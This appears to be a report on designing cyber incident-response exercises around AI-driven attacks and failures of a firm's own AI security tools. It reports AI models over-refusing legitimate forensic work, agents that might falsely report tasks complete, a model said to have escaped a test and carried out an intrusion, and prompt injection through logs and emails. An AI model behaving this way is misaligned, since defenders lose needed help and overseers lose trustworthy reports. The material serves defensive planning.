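The table uses all eight designs, which is a lot for one afternoon. A team new to these exercises could leave out the phone app or the invoicing agent, or both, without affecting the rest. The hour before minute 120 is worth keeping whole. Before the exercise, someone who knows the SOC but isn't taking part should read every inject and identify any that could not happen at the firm.

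### Comparing what different designs find

Nobody seems to have tested whether these designs expose more failures than an ordinary script. The closest study, by Tung and colleagues at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre, compares attack routes written by people with routes generated by a program. Their program, AEGIS, searches an exercise network for a working attack route, trying each step on the real machines. They used it in CIDeX 2025, a large national exercise where writing two attack routes by hand had taken up to 30 person-months.

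Over three days, six defending teams each faced two attacks written by people and one generated by AEGIS. Participants did not know which was which. Afterwards, 75 of them rated all three attacks on seven-point scales for perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the attacks as equivalent if the average ratings differed by less than half a standard deviation. The differences were all below a twentieth of a standard deviation.

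This is good evidence that participants find generated attacks about as convincing as handmade ones, at least in this exercise, but it doesn't show that both kinds reveal the same faults. The handmade attacks spread to 11 and 28 machines and left the intruder ways to get back in, while the generated ones reached three or four machines and left none. Only the handmade attacks could show whether defenders would overlook a way back in, yet the ratings were the same. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may therefore be enough for training. A planner who wants to find faults could equally conclude that the questionnaire doesn't measure whether an attack reveals them.

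For a better comparison, researchers could invent a company and put ten deliberate defects in its response plan, such as a deputy who has no login, a service account missing from the inventory, or a rule that two absent people must both approve a shutdown. They would randomly assign each team either a standard ransomware script or an AI scenario of equal length. Assessors who did not know which script a team had played would then count how many of the ten defects appeared in its list of findings.

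If the number of defects varies between teams with a standard deviation of two, and the researchers want to detect a difference of two defects between groups, they would need 2 × 7.85 × 2² ÷ 2², or about 16 teams per group. This uses the same error limits as the trials of exercises discussed earlier. A university or an industry association could run a study of that size. The standard deviation is a guess, and doubling it would raise the number to about 63 teams per group.

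The choice of defects could decide the result, however. If all ten concerned slow approvals, the AI scenario would be almost guaranteed to reveal more of them. Someone who has not seen either script should take the defects from real after-action reports. A third script, with the same events as the AI scenario but at a human attacker's pace, would also help. If it revealed just as many defects, the benefit would come from the portal and the service accounts rather than from speed.

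### Language models as scenario writers

Writing a good scenario takes time that small organisations often don't have. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, cite CISA guidance that suggests at least three months of planning for a tabletop, and propose using language models to shorten the work. The Center for Internet Security's *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Tabletop Exercise Development* (2025) also recommends language models to state and local governments to save time, but warns that users have to supply detailed data and prompts.

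The main risk is detail that sounds right but is wrong. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) measured this for cyber ranges, where a computer can check whether the described network can be built. The researchers gave 50 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. With a bare instruction, only 4 of the 50 results could be built, and 35 of the failures loaded without error but contained no machines. With an example and detailed instructions about vocabulary and software, 41 could be built. All 50 could be built when the model ran inside a system that limited it to components from a catalogue and checked and repaired its output. A much smaller open model did equally well inside the same system, so the checks mattered more than the choice of model.

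Even then, a few networks failed when the researchers switched them on. At the first attempt, 47 of the 50 passed with the larger model and 46 with the smaller. An earlier project, *AgentCyTE* (2025), also warned that unconstrained models write scenarios that look correct but don't run. Newer models may do better on the bare instruction, but a planner would still need a way to check.

A tabletop script doesn't run on a computer, so no software will reject its errors. The model may write an alert from a security product that the firm doesn't own, or have the backup account log in at 14:55 in one inject and at 15:10 in another. A participant will notice, and the group will spend ten minutes debating whether the discrepancy is a clue. These errors do more harm in an AI scenario than in others because some of the false information is deliberate, and participants can't practise spotting the attacker's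 invented records if the script also contains accidental ones.

*Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a sensible division of labour in which the planner keeps the facts of the incident in structured data and the model writes only selected pieces of text around them. For the pump manufacturer, a one-page fact sheet listing every account, machine, address and time in the scenario would be enough. The model would turn a line from the sheet into a plausible complaint from the warehouse manager. Someone then checks each inject against the sheet. Because the sheet includes real weaknesses, such as a portal without an owner, it should go only into an AI service the firm has approved for confidential material.

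Letting a model adapt injects during play is more ambitious. The attacker could then react afresh to every decision, which a controller with three prepared branches can't offer. *Evaluating ASCERT* compared repeated runs, with identical inputs, of a program that generates interactive cyber-range scenarios, but *Model-Based Authoring* notes that the scenarios could develop differently each time. That variation may be welcome in training, but in a test it means that two teams, or the same team a year apart, face different attacks, so nobody can tell whether a better result reflects a better response. Vykopal and colleagues mention another platform, by Watkins and colleagues, in which AI agents write injects in response to players' decisions, but its developers have so far published only a plan for evaluating it.

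Anwar and Liu's AgentBnB, the browser game with AI teammates described earlier, gives its models less control. Models play the incident captain, an analyst and a narrator for the attackers, and a separate assistant gives hints that become less specific as the player improves. Ordinary program code runs the game, which keeps the story from drifting far. The code draws four hidden attack cards, decides each turn by rolling a 20-sided die, and triggers injects on a roll of 1 or 20 or after three failures in a row. But a player needs 11 or more to succeed, so without a bonus a correct decision fails half the time, and winning shows little about skill.

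The pilot's four students rated their intention to use the AI version at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and the card game at 2.25. The question favoured the AI version because it asked how they would prepare alone for a job interview, after explaining that the card game was meant for groups and needed a facilitator. The students had no access to the physical cards during the study, and one failed the attention check. The pilot shows that someone can practise alone with AI teammates for an hour, which is useful for a new analyst, but not that a model can write injects that expose an organisation's faults.

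For now, a model is most useful to a planner before the exercise. It can draft twenty versions of an extortion email or suggest what the attacker might try each time the defenders block a move, and a person who knows the network can then discard the impossible ideas. During the exercise, the model can write the supplier's replies as long as the controller reads them before they are sent.

### The objection that basic controls matter more

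A security manager with a small budget may reasonably object that the weeks spent planning this exercise might have been better spent finding forgotten portals like the one the pump manufacturer left open. If the manufacturer had closed it, the three-hour scenario would never have started. According to the NCSC, attackers are exploiting no new weaknesses, and Martin quotes its view that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen.

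Some organisations are not ready for the full scenario. A firm that has no list of its internet-facing systems should make one first, and it can use a one-hour tabletop exercise to decide who should do that. Running the full scenario at this stage would produce a long list of predictable failures.

The objection is weaker for a firm that believes its basic controls are in place, because the scenario tests those controls. The expected decisions in the table are almost all old advice, such as knowing who owns each system, revoking exposed credentials and checking a claim before answering it. Firms now have less time to follow that advice. An inventory that takes a day to consult was good enough when an intruder needed a week, but it is useless at minute 35. Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, asks organisations both to bring their external systems under control and to have detection and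 response ready, and quotes a warning that the volume, intensity and duration of these attacks can overwhelm them.

Before writing any injects, the planner can spend a morning asking for the list of external systems, the register of service accounts and the name of the person authorised to shut down the sales server. If anything is missing, the planner can pass it to the security manager to fix straight away. If all three are available, the scenario can test whether the analyst can find and use them within ten minutes.

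## Rehearsing the failure of the organisation's own AI tools

The pump manufacturer's scenario tests staff against the attacker's software but does not test them on a failure of their own. If the contracted SOC sorts alerts with an AI tool, the analyst may get through the 40 alerts at minute 10 very quickly, unless the tool stops responding at minute 12. The tool could also keep responding but sort alerts wrongly, which is harder to notice.

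### What depends on AI, and on which provider

The planner first needs to list the response steps that depend on AI. Few organisations run their own models. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, writes that security teams have in effect outsourced the "brain" of their operations to a handful of providers. Two products with different names may therefore use the same model, and often the customer can find out only by asking the suppliers.

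The pump manufacturer's list might look like this:

| Step | Tool | Model provider | Login | If the tool is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Email filter | The filter's maker | Company login | Staff report suspicious messages by phone |
| Triage | The SOC contractor's alert assistant | Provider A | Contractor's login | The analyst reads each alert |
| Investigation | The IT manager's log assistant | Provider A | Company login | Saved searches, run by hand |
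| Containment | Software that isolates machines | None (fixed rules) | Company login | A technician unplugs the machine |
| Updates to managers | Drafting assistant | Provider A | Company login | A phone call and a one-page template |

If provider A fails, triage, investigation and updates all slow down at the same time. The dependencies in the login column are easier to overlook. If an intruder steals an administrator's account and the firm shuts down its company login as a precaution, the technician can no longer open the software that isolates machines, even though that software still works.

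The list should also record what each tool can read and what it can change. An assistant that only summarises logs can mislead an analyst, while one that can also disable accounts can stop the warehouse from shipping.

### Outages and rate limits

A cloud tool stops working when the provider's service fails or when the customer reaches a rate limit (the maximum number of requests an account may send in a given time). IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) records 78 minutes of errors across all the main Claude models. Some requests still succeeded, but all the models were affected, so switching to a smaller one would not have been a reliable fallback. Outages are fairly common. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists at least six Anthropic incidents between 10 and 16 November, one of which affected only purchases.

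An outage would rarely coincide with an attack by chance. If a provider had one 78-minute outage a week, a three-hour attack would overlap with it about 2.6 percent of the time (258 of the week's 10,080 minutes). Rate limits are more worrying because the attack can trigger them. A limit of 60 alert summaries an hour may be enough on an ordinary night, but if an attack set off 200 alerts, summarising them would take more than three hours.

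To simulate either problem, a controller removes the analyst's access to the tool in a copy of the alert queue at a planned time. The live tool should stay on, since a real intrusion could happen during the exercise.

The exercise should leave the cause of the failure unclear at first. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes a run of failures in mid-November at Microsoft 365, the US aviation authority and several large banks, just as the FBI's warning about ARTEX was spreading. Officials linked none of them to an attack, but a security team could not have known that in the first ten minutes. A good team spends perhaps five minutes checking whether the fault lies with the provider, its own network or an intruder. Whatever it finds, it then starts sorting alerts by hand and warns the incident lead that triage will be slower.

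### Refusals during forensic work

AI providers use training and filters to stop their models from helping criminals break into systems. An analyst who uses one of these models to investigate a break-in has to submit the criminal's commands and malicious files, and the safeguards may mistake the request for an attempt at hacking.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and the company's own AI triage helped to detect it. When staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download), which they ran on their own servers, and finished in hours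 an analysis that would usually take days.

Hugging Face did not name the model that failed it, according to Fortune (2026). Bianco reports that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, and that switching models delayed the response. Neither Bianco nor Hugging Face says how long the delay lasted. Bianco adds that Hugging Face could improvise a replacement because its business is hosting open models, and that most organisations could not do the same.

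*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that student defenders made to AI models during a US competition, where the students protected live systems from professional attackers. The models refused or gave only evasive help in 12.2 percent of cases overall, 18.9 percent for incident response and 34.3 percent for malware analysis. Requests in which students said the work was authorised had a refusal rate of 21.8 percent, against 11.6 percent for the others. When the researchers removed that statement from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent.

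The three models in that study date from 2024, so a planner shouldn't reuse the percentages. But even a low refusal rate matters in a long investigation. If a model had a 2 percent chance of refusing each request, independently of the others, an analyst who made 20 requests would have about a one in three chance of at least one refusal.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give verified security specialists fewer automatic refusals. But InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports user complaints that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal another. A provider may also pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic announced for some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. An analyst who misses the notice of the switch may mistake a poorer answer for the stronger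 model's best work.

The safest test uses records from an old incident. Staff remove passwords and personal data, then submit the same ten forensic questions to each AI tool on three different days, noting every refusal, vague answer or change of model. During an exercise, a controller can hand the analyst a printed refusal. The analyst should switch to the fallback after one or two attempts; spending half an hour rewording the request counts as a failure. The analyst should also write down which part of the evidence nobody has analysed yet.

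Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent might fail silently and report the task complete. An exercise involving such an agent should therefore include a step it can't finish, to test whether anyone notices that the step wasn't done.

Hugging Face advises that, before an incident, defenders vet a capable model they can run themselves. Self-hosting also keeps stolen passwords in the logs away from an outside provider. For a firm with 400 employees and one IT manager, it is probably more realistic to ask the SOC contractor what it would use if an AI model refused to help, and to have the contractor demonstrate it.

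### Confident wrong verdicts

AI triage can mistake an attack for a harmless event, or a harmless event for an attack, and give an equally fluent explanation for either. False alarms can also do damage. In April 2025, Microsoft's security software wrongly flagged links to Adobe's document service as malicious. Worried users then uploaded the documents to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files in an isolated environment. Uploads from free accounts were public, and ANY.RUN reported that more than a thousand files containing sensitive business data had leaked this way.

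An experiment in medicine shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

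Alerts differ from mammograms, and an analyst can often look for more evidence in another system. But a busy analyst may not do so, and experience only partly protected the radiologists. An organisation can copy the method by changing a few of the AI tool's verdicts in a recorded set of alerts, and the drill later in this section is based on this.

In a good response, the analyst corrects the bad verdict and tells colleagues that the tool made a mistake. Someone also reopens the similar alerts that the tool has already closed.

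### Prompt injection in logs and emails

An intruder can choose some of the text in a company's logs, such as the username in a failed login or the subject line of an email. They can therefore plant instructions for the defenders' AI tool without logging in to it.

In June 2025, Check Point Research described a malware sample containing text meant to make an AI analysis tool declare it clean. The text failed against the models the researchers tried. In the same month, Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which a single email could have made the assistant leak company data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers. These cases show that attackers are interested in manipulating AI tools through the content those tools read, and that this can work against widely used products. They do not show how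 often it succeeds against security tools.

The FBI recommends designing any internal system that reads untrusted outside information so that it cannot make payments, modify records or change system settings without human validation. This is difficult to apply in a security operations centre (SOC), because its AI tools routinely read text written by attackers and the FBI recommends automatic containment in the same notice. An organisation could follow both recommendations by having fixed rules trigger containment, without relying on a language model's judgement. It would need to decide separately which actions should be automatic, and test that decision.

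The exercise controller can simulate a prompt injection by writing a false summary by hand, leaving out one successful login, and giving it to the analyst as the AI tool's output. The raw log contains the login and, beside it, a placeholder such as "[text addressed to the AI tool]". The exercise doesn't need a working injection, and putting one into a live system would be unwise.

The analyst should open the raw log before anyone acts on the summary. A team that finds the placeholder should treat it as evidence of an intruder and recheck everything the tool has concluded from the same source. Rerunning the tool on the same log is a poor check, because the text that caused the error is still there.

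### Harmful automatic action and the CrowdStrike outage

A security tool that can block an intruder can also block the organisation's legitimate work by mistake. In spring 2025, a machine-learning filter in Microsoft's Exchange Online wrongly sent email from Gmail accounts to junk folders. A similar error could delay sales without anyone noticing at a firm whose dealers order by email.

The largest case involved an ordinary software fault rather than an AI decision. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon security sensor on customers' Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the file caused the sensor to look for a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20. Because the sensor runs deep inside the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer, often again at each restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were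 affected. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was also the length of the Claude outage of November 2026. The Claude outage ended for customers when the service recovered, but after the CrowdStrike update, technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, often by hand. Computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

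The sensor had permission to load new instructions everywhere at once, which is the useful detail for an exercise. An AI tool with permission to isolate machines could cause similar harm without a faulty update. For example, it could mistake the nightly backup for theft and cut off every server involved.

In a functional exercise, the controller announces that the tool has isolated 60 machines, including the one that prints the warehouse's shipping labels. Staff have to find out who can suspend the tool's power to act and decide which machines to release first. They should also actually isolate and release one spare laptop, because isolation may cut off access to the console needed for the release.

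A good team suspends the tool's automatic actions but leaves its monitoring on, because uninstalling the tool would remove that monitoring during a possible attack. The team then checks each machine before releasing it, since the tool may have correctly flagged one or two of the 60.

### Theft of the tool's own credentials

An AI security tool usually holds two kinds of credential. One is the key used to access and pay for the model, and the other gives the tool access to the company's logs, mailboxes or isolation controls.

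Criminals steal the first kind to use expensive models or resell access to them. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) mentions one victim with an unexpected bill of $25,000 and another with a bill of nearly $1 million. An attacker stole a key from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, through an app that one of its researchers ran on a personal cloud server. The attacker prompted an AI agent to reveal the key, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

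METR's staff did not notice the theft because they were used to strange rate-limit errors. The Stack reports that they also had free access to the models, so they saw no rising bill. A rate-limit error can therefore be the first sign of a theft, but staff who see an outage every few days may dismiss it.

The response to a key theft can also disable the tool. In October 2026, attackers broke into an old system of OpenCode, an AI programming tool, and used customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reported that the keys may have been exposed. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed to be exposed, according to InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці. Хакери зламали консоль OpenCode* (2026). The attackers kept trying to break in for 48 hours, and OpenCode's team had to run defensive AI agents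 around the clock. A defender in that position needs the key those agents use to keep working.

The second kind of credential is more dangerous because an intruder who holds it could read whatever the tool reads and perhaps release a machine the tool had isolated. None of these three cases went that far. The FBI recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, which would limit the damage.

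In an exercise, the controller can phone the SOC, posing as the AI provider, and say that the provider has just blocked the company's key after unusual use at three in the morning. Someone should be able to issue a new key on a test copy of the tool within half an hour. Replacing the key fixes the outage but leaves the possible intrusion uninvestigated, so staff should also ask what else a thief could have reached from where the key was stored, and revoke any other credential the tool uses until they know.

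### CISA's AI exercises of 2024

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents in 2024, before most of these cases. The first lasted four hours and gathered more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*.

Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes an exercise in which attackers got past an AI agent that an organisation had customised to protect its email. Some of the government participants joined only for the last of the three modules, so industry participants had to work with newcomers after the incident had begun. Any exercise can easily copy this by keeping the outside responders out of the room for the first hour. Whoever briefs them will find out how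 much of the team's knowledge exists only in an AI-written summary that nobody has checked.

Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco for more than 90 experts. The exercise tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists collaboration and information sharing as the main objectives, along with the participants' own response procedures.

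josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, a commentary on the exercise, found it valuable but considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to work on. A single company can ask a narrower question. If its email filter let through a fake invoice last Tuesday, could anyone find out today which other messages got past it in the same way? The discussion will show whether anyone knows how, though only a search of the real mail system will show whether it works.

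### What happens when people take over

Research on automation explains why a written fallback may not be enough. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automation leaves the operators of industrial plants to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. They get little practice at the work they may have to take over, and they are likely to have to do it when it is hardest. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person, the person can't properly check its decisions in real time.

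Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but later experiments mostly support it. Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This harm was greatest when the automation selected the action as well as analysing information.

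For a SOC, this suggests that a tool that gathers evidence about an alert is safer to lose than one that recommends closing it. The experiments mostly used simulated control tasks, and nobody tried to deceive the participants. Analysts may do better because they can check a second source, or worse because an attacker may have planned the failure.

Skill can also decline among experienced people. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot polyps, growths that can become cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the technology was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

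This was an observational study, so something else may have caused the decline. For example, the centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired doctors may find fewer polyps. Finding polyps is also a visual skill that the doctors used every day, while an analyst's work is more varied. No comparable figure seems to exist for security analysts. Still, a decline within months among experienced doctors is a good reason not to assume that an analyst who could sort alerts by hand in 2024 still can.

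Trials of AI assistants for security analysts have mostly measured how analysts perform when the assistant is working. In a randomised trial that Microsoft published in 2024, experienced analysts using its Security Copilot were 22 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study with the supplier Dropzone AI, tested 148 participants and found that investigations were 45 to 61 percent faster with AI assistance. Companies that sell such assistants were involved in both trials, and the models have improved since. The results support using the tools, but they don't show how the same analysts would perform if the assistant failed.

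### A triage drill in three rounds

An organisation can test how its analysts cope when their AI tool fails by having them sort alerts three times, first with the tool, then without it, and then with the tool again while 10 percent of its verdicts are secretly wrong. Fully checking every alert would take more than a day, so the analysts make only a first decision on each one, to escalate it or close it.

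The organiser prepares three sets of 40 old alerts, similar in difficulty, and removes anything that reveals the original outcome. Each set contains six real attacks and 34 harmless events. The organiser saves the tool's verdicts with the alerts and corrects any mistakes in them for the first round. For the third round, the organiser changes four verdicts so that three attacks are labelled harmless and one harmless event is labelled an attack. The verdicts are then 90 percent correct overall but wrong about half of the attacks, and a tool advertised as 90 percent accurate could have the same error rates.

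The exercise runs in a copy of the alert queue, because a false verdict in the live one could hide a real intrusion. Some weeks beforehand, managers tell the analysts that future drills may include faulty tools, without saying when. Otherwise the third round would feel like a trick, and the analysts might become more wary of exercises than of wrong verdicts. The rounds are best held on different days. If several analysts take part, each should get the sets in a different order, so that an easy set doesn't favour one condition.

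These results are invented, for a single analyst:

| Measure | Tool working | No tool | Four wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 40 alerts | 50 minutes | 130 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Attacks missed, out of 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless alerts escalated | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| First reported doubt about the tool | None | Does not apply | At alert 31, minute 40 |

Without the tool, the analyst is nearly as accurate but much slower. In the daytime budget, alerts arrive at minute 15, and the steps after triage take 95 minutes. To beat an attacker who needs 180 minutes, the analyst must escalate the right alert by minute 85, which leaves 70 minutes for sorting. At 3.25 minutes each, the analyst can check 21 of the 40 alerts. If the analyst works through them in order and the right alert could be anywhere in the queue, the chance of reaching it in time is only about half. The fallback therefore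 needs a rule for which alerts to open first, such as starting with successful logins to the sales server.

The third round is the most worrying. It took only two minutes longer than the first, so the analyst can hardly have checked anything by hand. The analyst caught one hidden attack, but perhaps only because it looked odd.

Spot checks help less than one might hope. In the third round, the tool marks 36 alerts as harmless, and three of these are attacks. If the analyst picks *n* of the 36 at random and a manual check always reveals the truth, the probability of finding at least one hidden attack is:

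1 − [(36 − *n*)(35 − *n*)(34 − *n*)] ÷ (36 × 35 × 34)

Sorting alerts with the tool takes 50 of the 70 minutes and leaves 20 minutes, enough for six checks. Six checks find a hidden attack 43 percent of the time. Eighteen would find one 89 percent of the time but take almost an hour. A second analyst could do the eighteen checks, or the team could stop choosing alerts at random and always check those about its most important systems.

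One analyst's score is weak evidence of how the whole team would perform. If six analysts each face three hidden attacks and together catch 12 of the 18, the team's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 to 87 percent, and even that range assumes the 18 results are independent. The drill is better at revealing a large problem, such as a team in which nobody questions the tool at all, than at showing a small improvement since last year.

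At the end of the exercise, the organiser shows the analysts every altered verdict and asks what would have helped them notice it. If they missed alterations because the tool displays its verdict above the evidence, hiding the verdict until the analyst has opened the log might do more good than another training session.

### Letting the tool back in

The drill should continue until the tool is back in use, because staff also have to decide when to trust it again. After a real failure, a manager may want the tool back within the hour because the queue is growing, while the analysts it misled may never want to use it again and would lose the time it saves.

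The cause of the failure determines what staff do first. After an outage, they check that the tool has processed the alerts it missed, since it may have skipped them without warning. After a refusal, they finish the analysis that the model did not complete. After prompt injection or credential theft, they remove the planted text or replace the credentials before restarting anything. They also review the verdicts the tool gave while it was unreliable, starting with the alerts it closed, because nobody has looked at those.

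The tool should then sort a set of old alerts with known answers. The drill's 40 alerts are too few to measure how often it misses attacks. A tool that catches all six attacks in a set could, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, still miss up to 39 percent of similar attacks. If it catches 300 out of 300, that limit falls to about 1 percent. Collecting 300 attacks in advance is worthwhile because the tool can sort them quickly, whereas a person would need days. The set should include some recent attacks, and the supplier should not have had access to it.

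A clean result covers only the kinds of attack in the collection, so for the first few days the tool can work alongside analysts who record their own decision before seeing its verdict. The organisation restores the tool's permissions in stages, first to gather evidence, then to recommend actions, and last any power to isolate machines or disable accounts. In an exercise, the controller can ask the incident lead at each stage who is allowed to approve the next one. If the incident lead can name only the supplier's support desk, the decision rests with a company that has an interest in returning its product to service.

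## Testing who or what may contain an attack without asking

Staff who restore a security tool's power to isolate machines must also decide when it may do so without approval. The same question applies to the analyst on night duty, who may know what to do but still have to wake someone for permission.

Approval is often the longest delay an organisation can control. The attacker sets the pace of the attack, and checking an alert properly takes skilled work, but approval mostly consists of finding someone, explaining the situation and waiting for an answer. The organisation can do much of that before any attack. In the time budget, approval is the longest step both by day (45 minutes) and at night (120 minutes). If an executive decides in advance that the analyst may disconnect the sales server, the firm eliminates that delay without buying anything.

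### Four levels of authority

An organisation can choose a different level of authority for each containment action. The table shows when the pump manufacturer would contain the night attack at each level, if a single alert reaches the SOC at minute 15 and the attacker needs 180 minutes.

| Level of authority | What happens after the alert | Contained at minute | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
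| A person decides each time | The analyst escalates, an executive approves and a technician acts | 225 | Stopping the factory's furnaces |
| On-call staff decide under standing permission | The analyst checks the alert and tells the technician to act | 75 | Isolating the sales server |
| Software acts and a person reviews | A rule isolates the machine, and the analyst checks the case afterwards | About 15 | Isolating an office laptop |
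| Software acts alone | A rule acts, and nobody checks the individual case | About 15 | Blocking a known malicious website |

Standing permission is a written decision, made in advance, that lets named staff take a particular action on a particular system. It saves 150 minutes here, and automatic containment saves only another 60. For one alert and a three-hour attack, standing permission for staff is enough. If five alerts arrive together, analysts with standing permission contain the attack in time only if the real alert is among the first three they open. If an attack were as fast as the 16-minute one in Booz Allen's laboratory, only software could contain it in time, and only barely.

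Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that the NCSC's interim guidance on AI agents begins with a similar choice. The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls, because an agent that acts more freely can do more damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. It also advises against relying on the model's built-in safety features.

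### What the FBI, CISA and the NCSC advise

In its notice of 5 December, the FBI advises letting software revoke credentials and isolate systems, and having staff review these actions afterwards. Its reason is that AI agents can combine several small misconfigurations into administrator access much faster than people can.

Five days earlier, CISA had made a more modest request, telling organisations to identify the owners of their systems and designate people who may carry out containment actions already approved and tested. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, calls this advance authorisation. CISA also wants organisations to rehearse their response to attacks on public-facing systems, stolen identities, misuse of the interfaces between programs, and exposed passwords or keys. A firm with no standing permissions could start by writing a permission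 for each of these four situations.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that autonomous defence is ready. He argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The first reason, as Martin reports, is that an attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, such as malware contacting its operator, while defensive software often gets none. If a server goes quiet after it is isolated, the attack may have stopped, or there may never have been one.

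Defenders also have more to lose from a mistake than attackers do, because a bad defensive action affects the live systems it was meant to protect, while a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Chismon gives the examples of a patch that takes down the company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that if the company's IT goes down, some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence as the cause.

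These positions are closer than they sound, because Chismon is mainly concerned with AI that chooses defensive actions itself, while the FBI names two actions that a fixed rule can trigger. A manager can approve such a rule in advance and answer for it later. But fixed rules can also take down live systems, and the CrowdStrike outage happened without any AI decision. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy among attackers' advantages. Automatic containment reduces the bureaucracy but makes reliability more important.

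Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence, and judging any automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop is a good candidate for automation on all five criteria, because it inconveniences one person and a technician can undo it. Revoking the "dealer-sync" account is a poor candidate, because it stops every dealer's orders and someone has to set up a new credential.

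### Cyber Shield

The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, a national programme for the kind of defence that Chismon considers immature. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of AI agents working on critical infrastructure, in which a red agent looks for weaknesses and a blue agent defends against attacks in real time. The programme's aims include repairing vulnerabilities automatically and containing breaches, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).

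The NCSC justifies the programme by arguing that AI can shorten an attacker's search for weaknesses from weeks to minutes, which could overwhelm traditional defences. A national system could also use what one organisation learns about an attack to protect others. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) reports that the agents would work within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators.

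Much of this doesn't exist yet. Automated scanning of British networks exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC lists six functions that Cyber Shield needs. One is reliable and explainable AI, which is close to what Chismon finds missing. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the capability operational within five years.

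In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the programme £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. The Treasury also plans to scope a regulatory sandbox (normally a supervised trial under adapted rules) for security tools that use AI agents. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) points out that the Treasury has not said when the tools will be in use or how far they will act without human oversight.

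Security companies have welcomed the plan with reservations. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said in July that organisations were typically getting the basics wrong rather than falling to sophisticated AI-driven attacks. Organisations did fall to AI-driven attacks in the autumn, though these mostly exploited the same basic failures. Michael Adjei of Illumio warned that agents would depend on an organisation's existing records and controls and could amplify any weaknesses in them. At the pump manufacturer, for example, an agent could hardly protect a dealer portal that is missing from the firm's list of systems.

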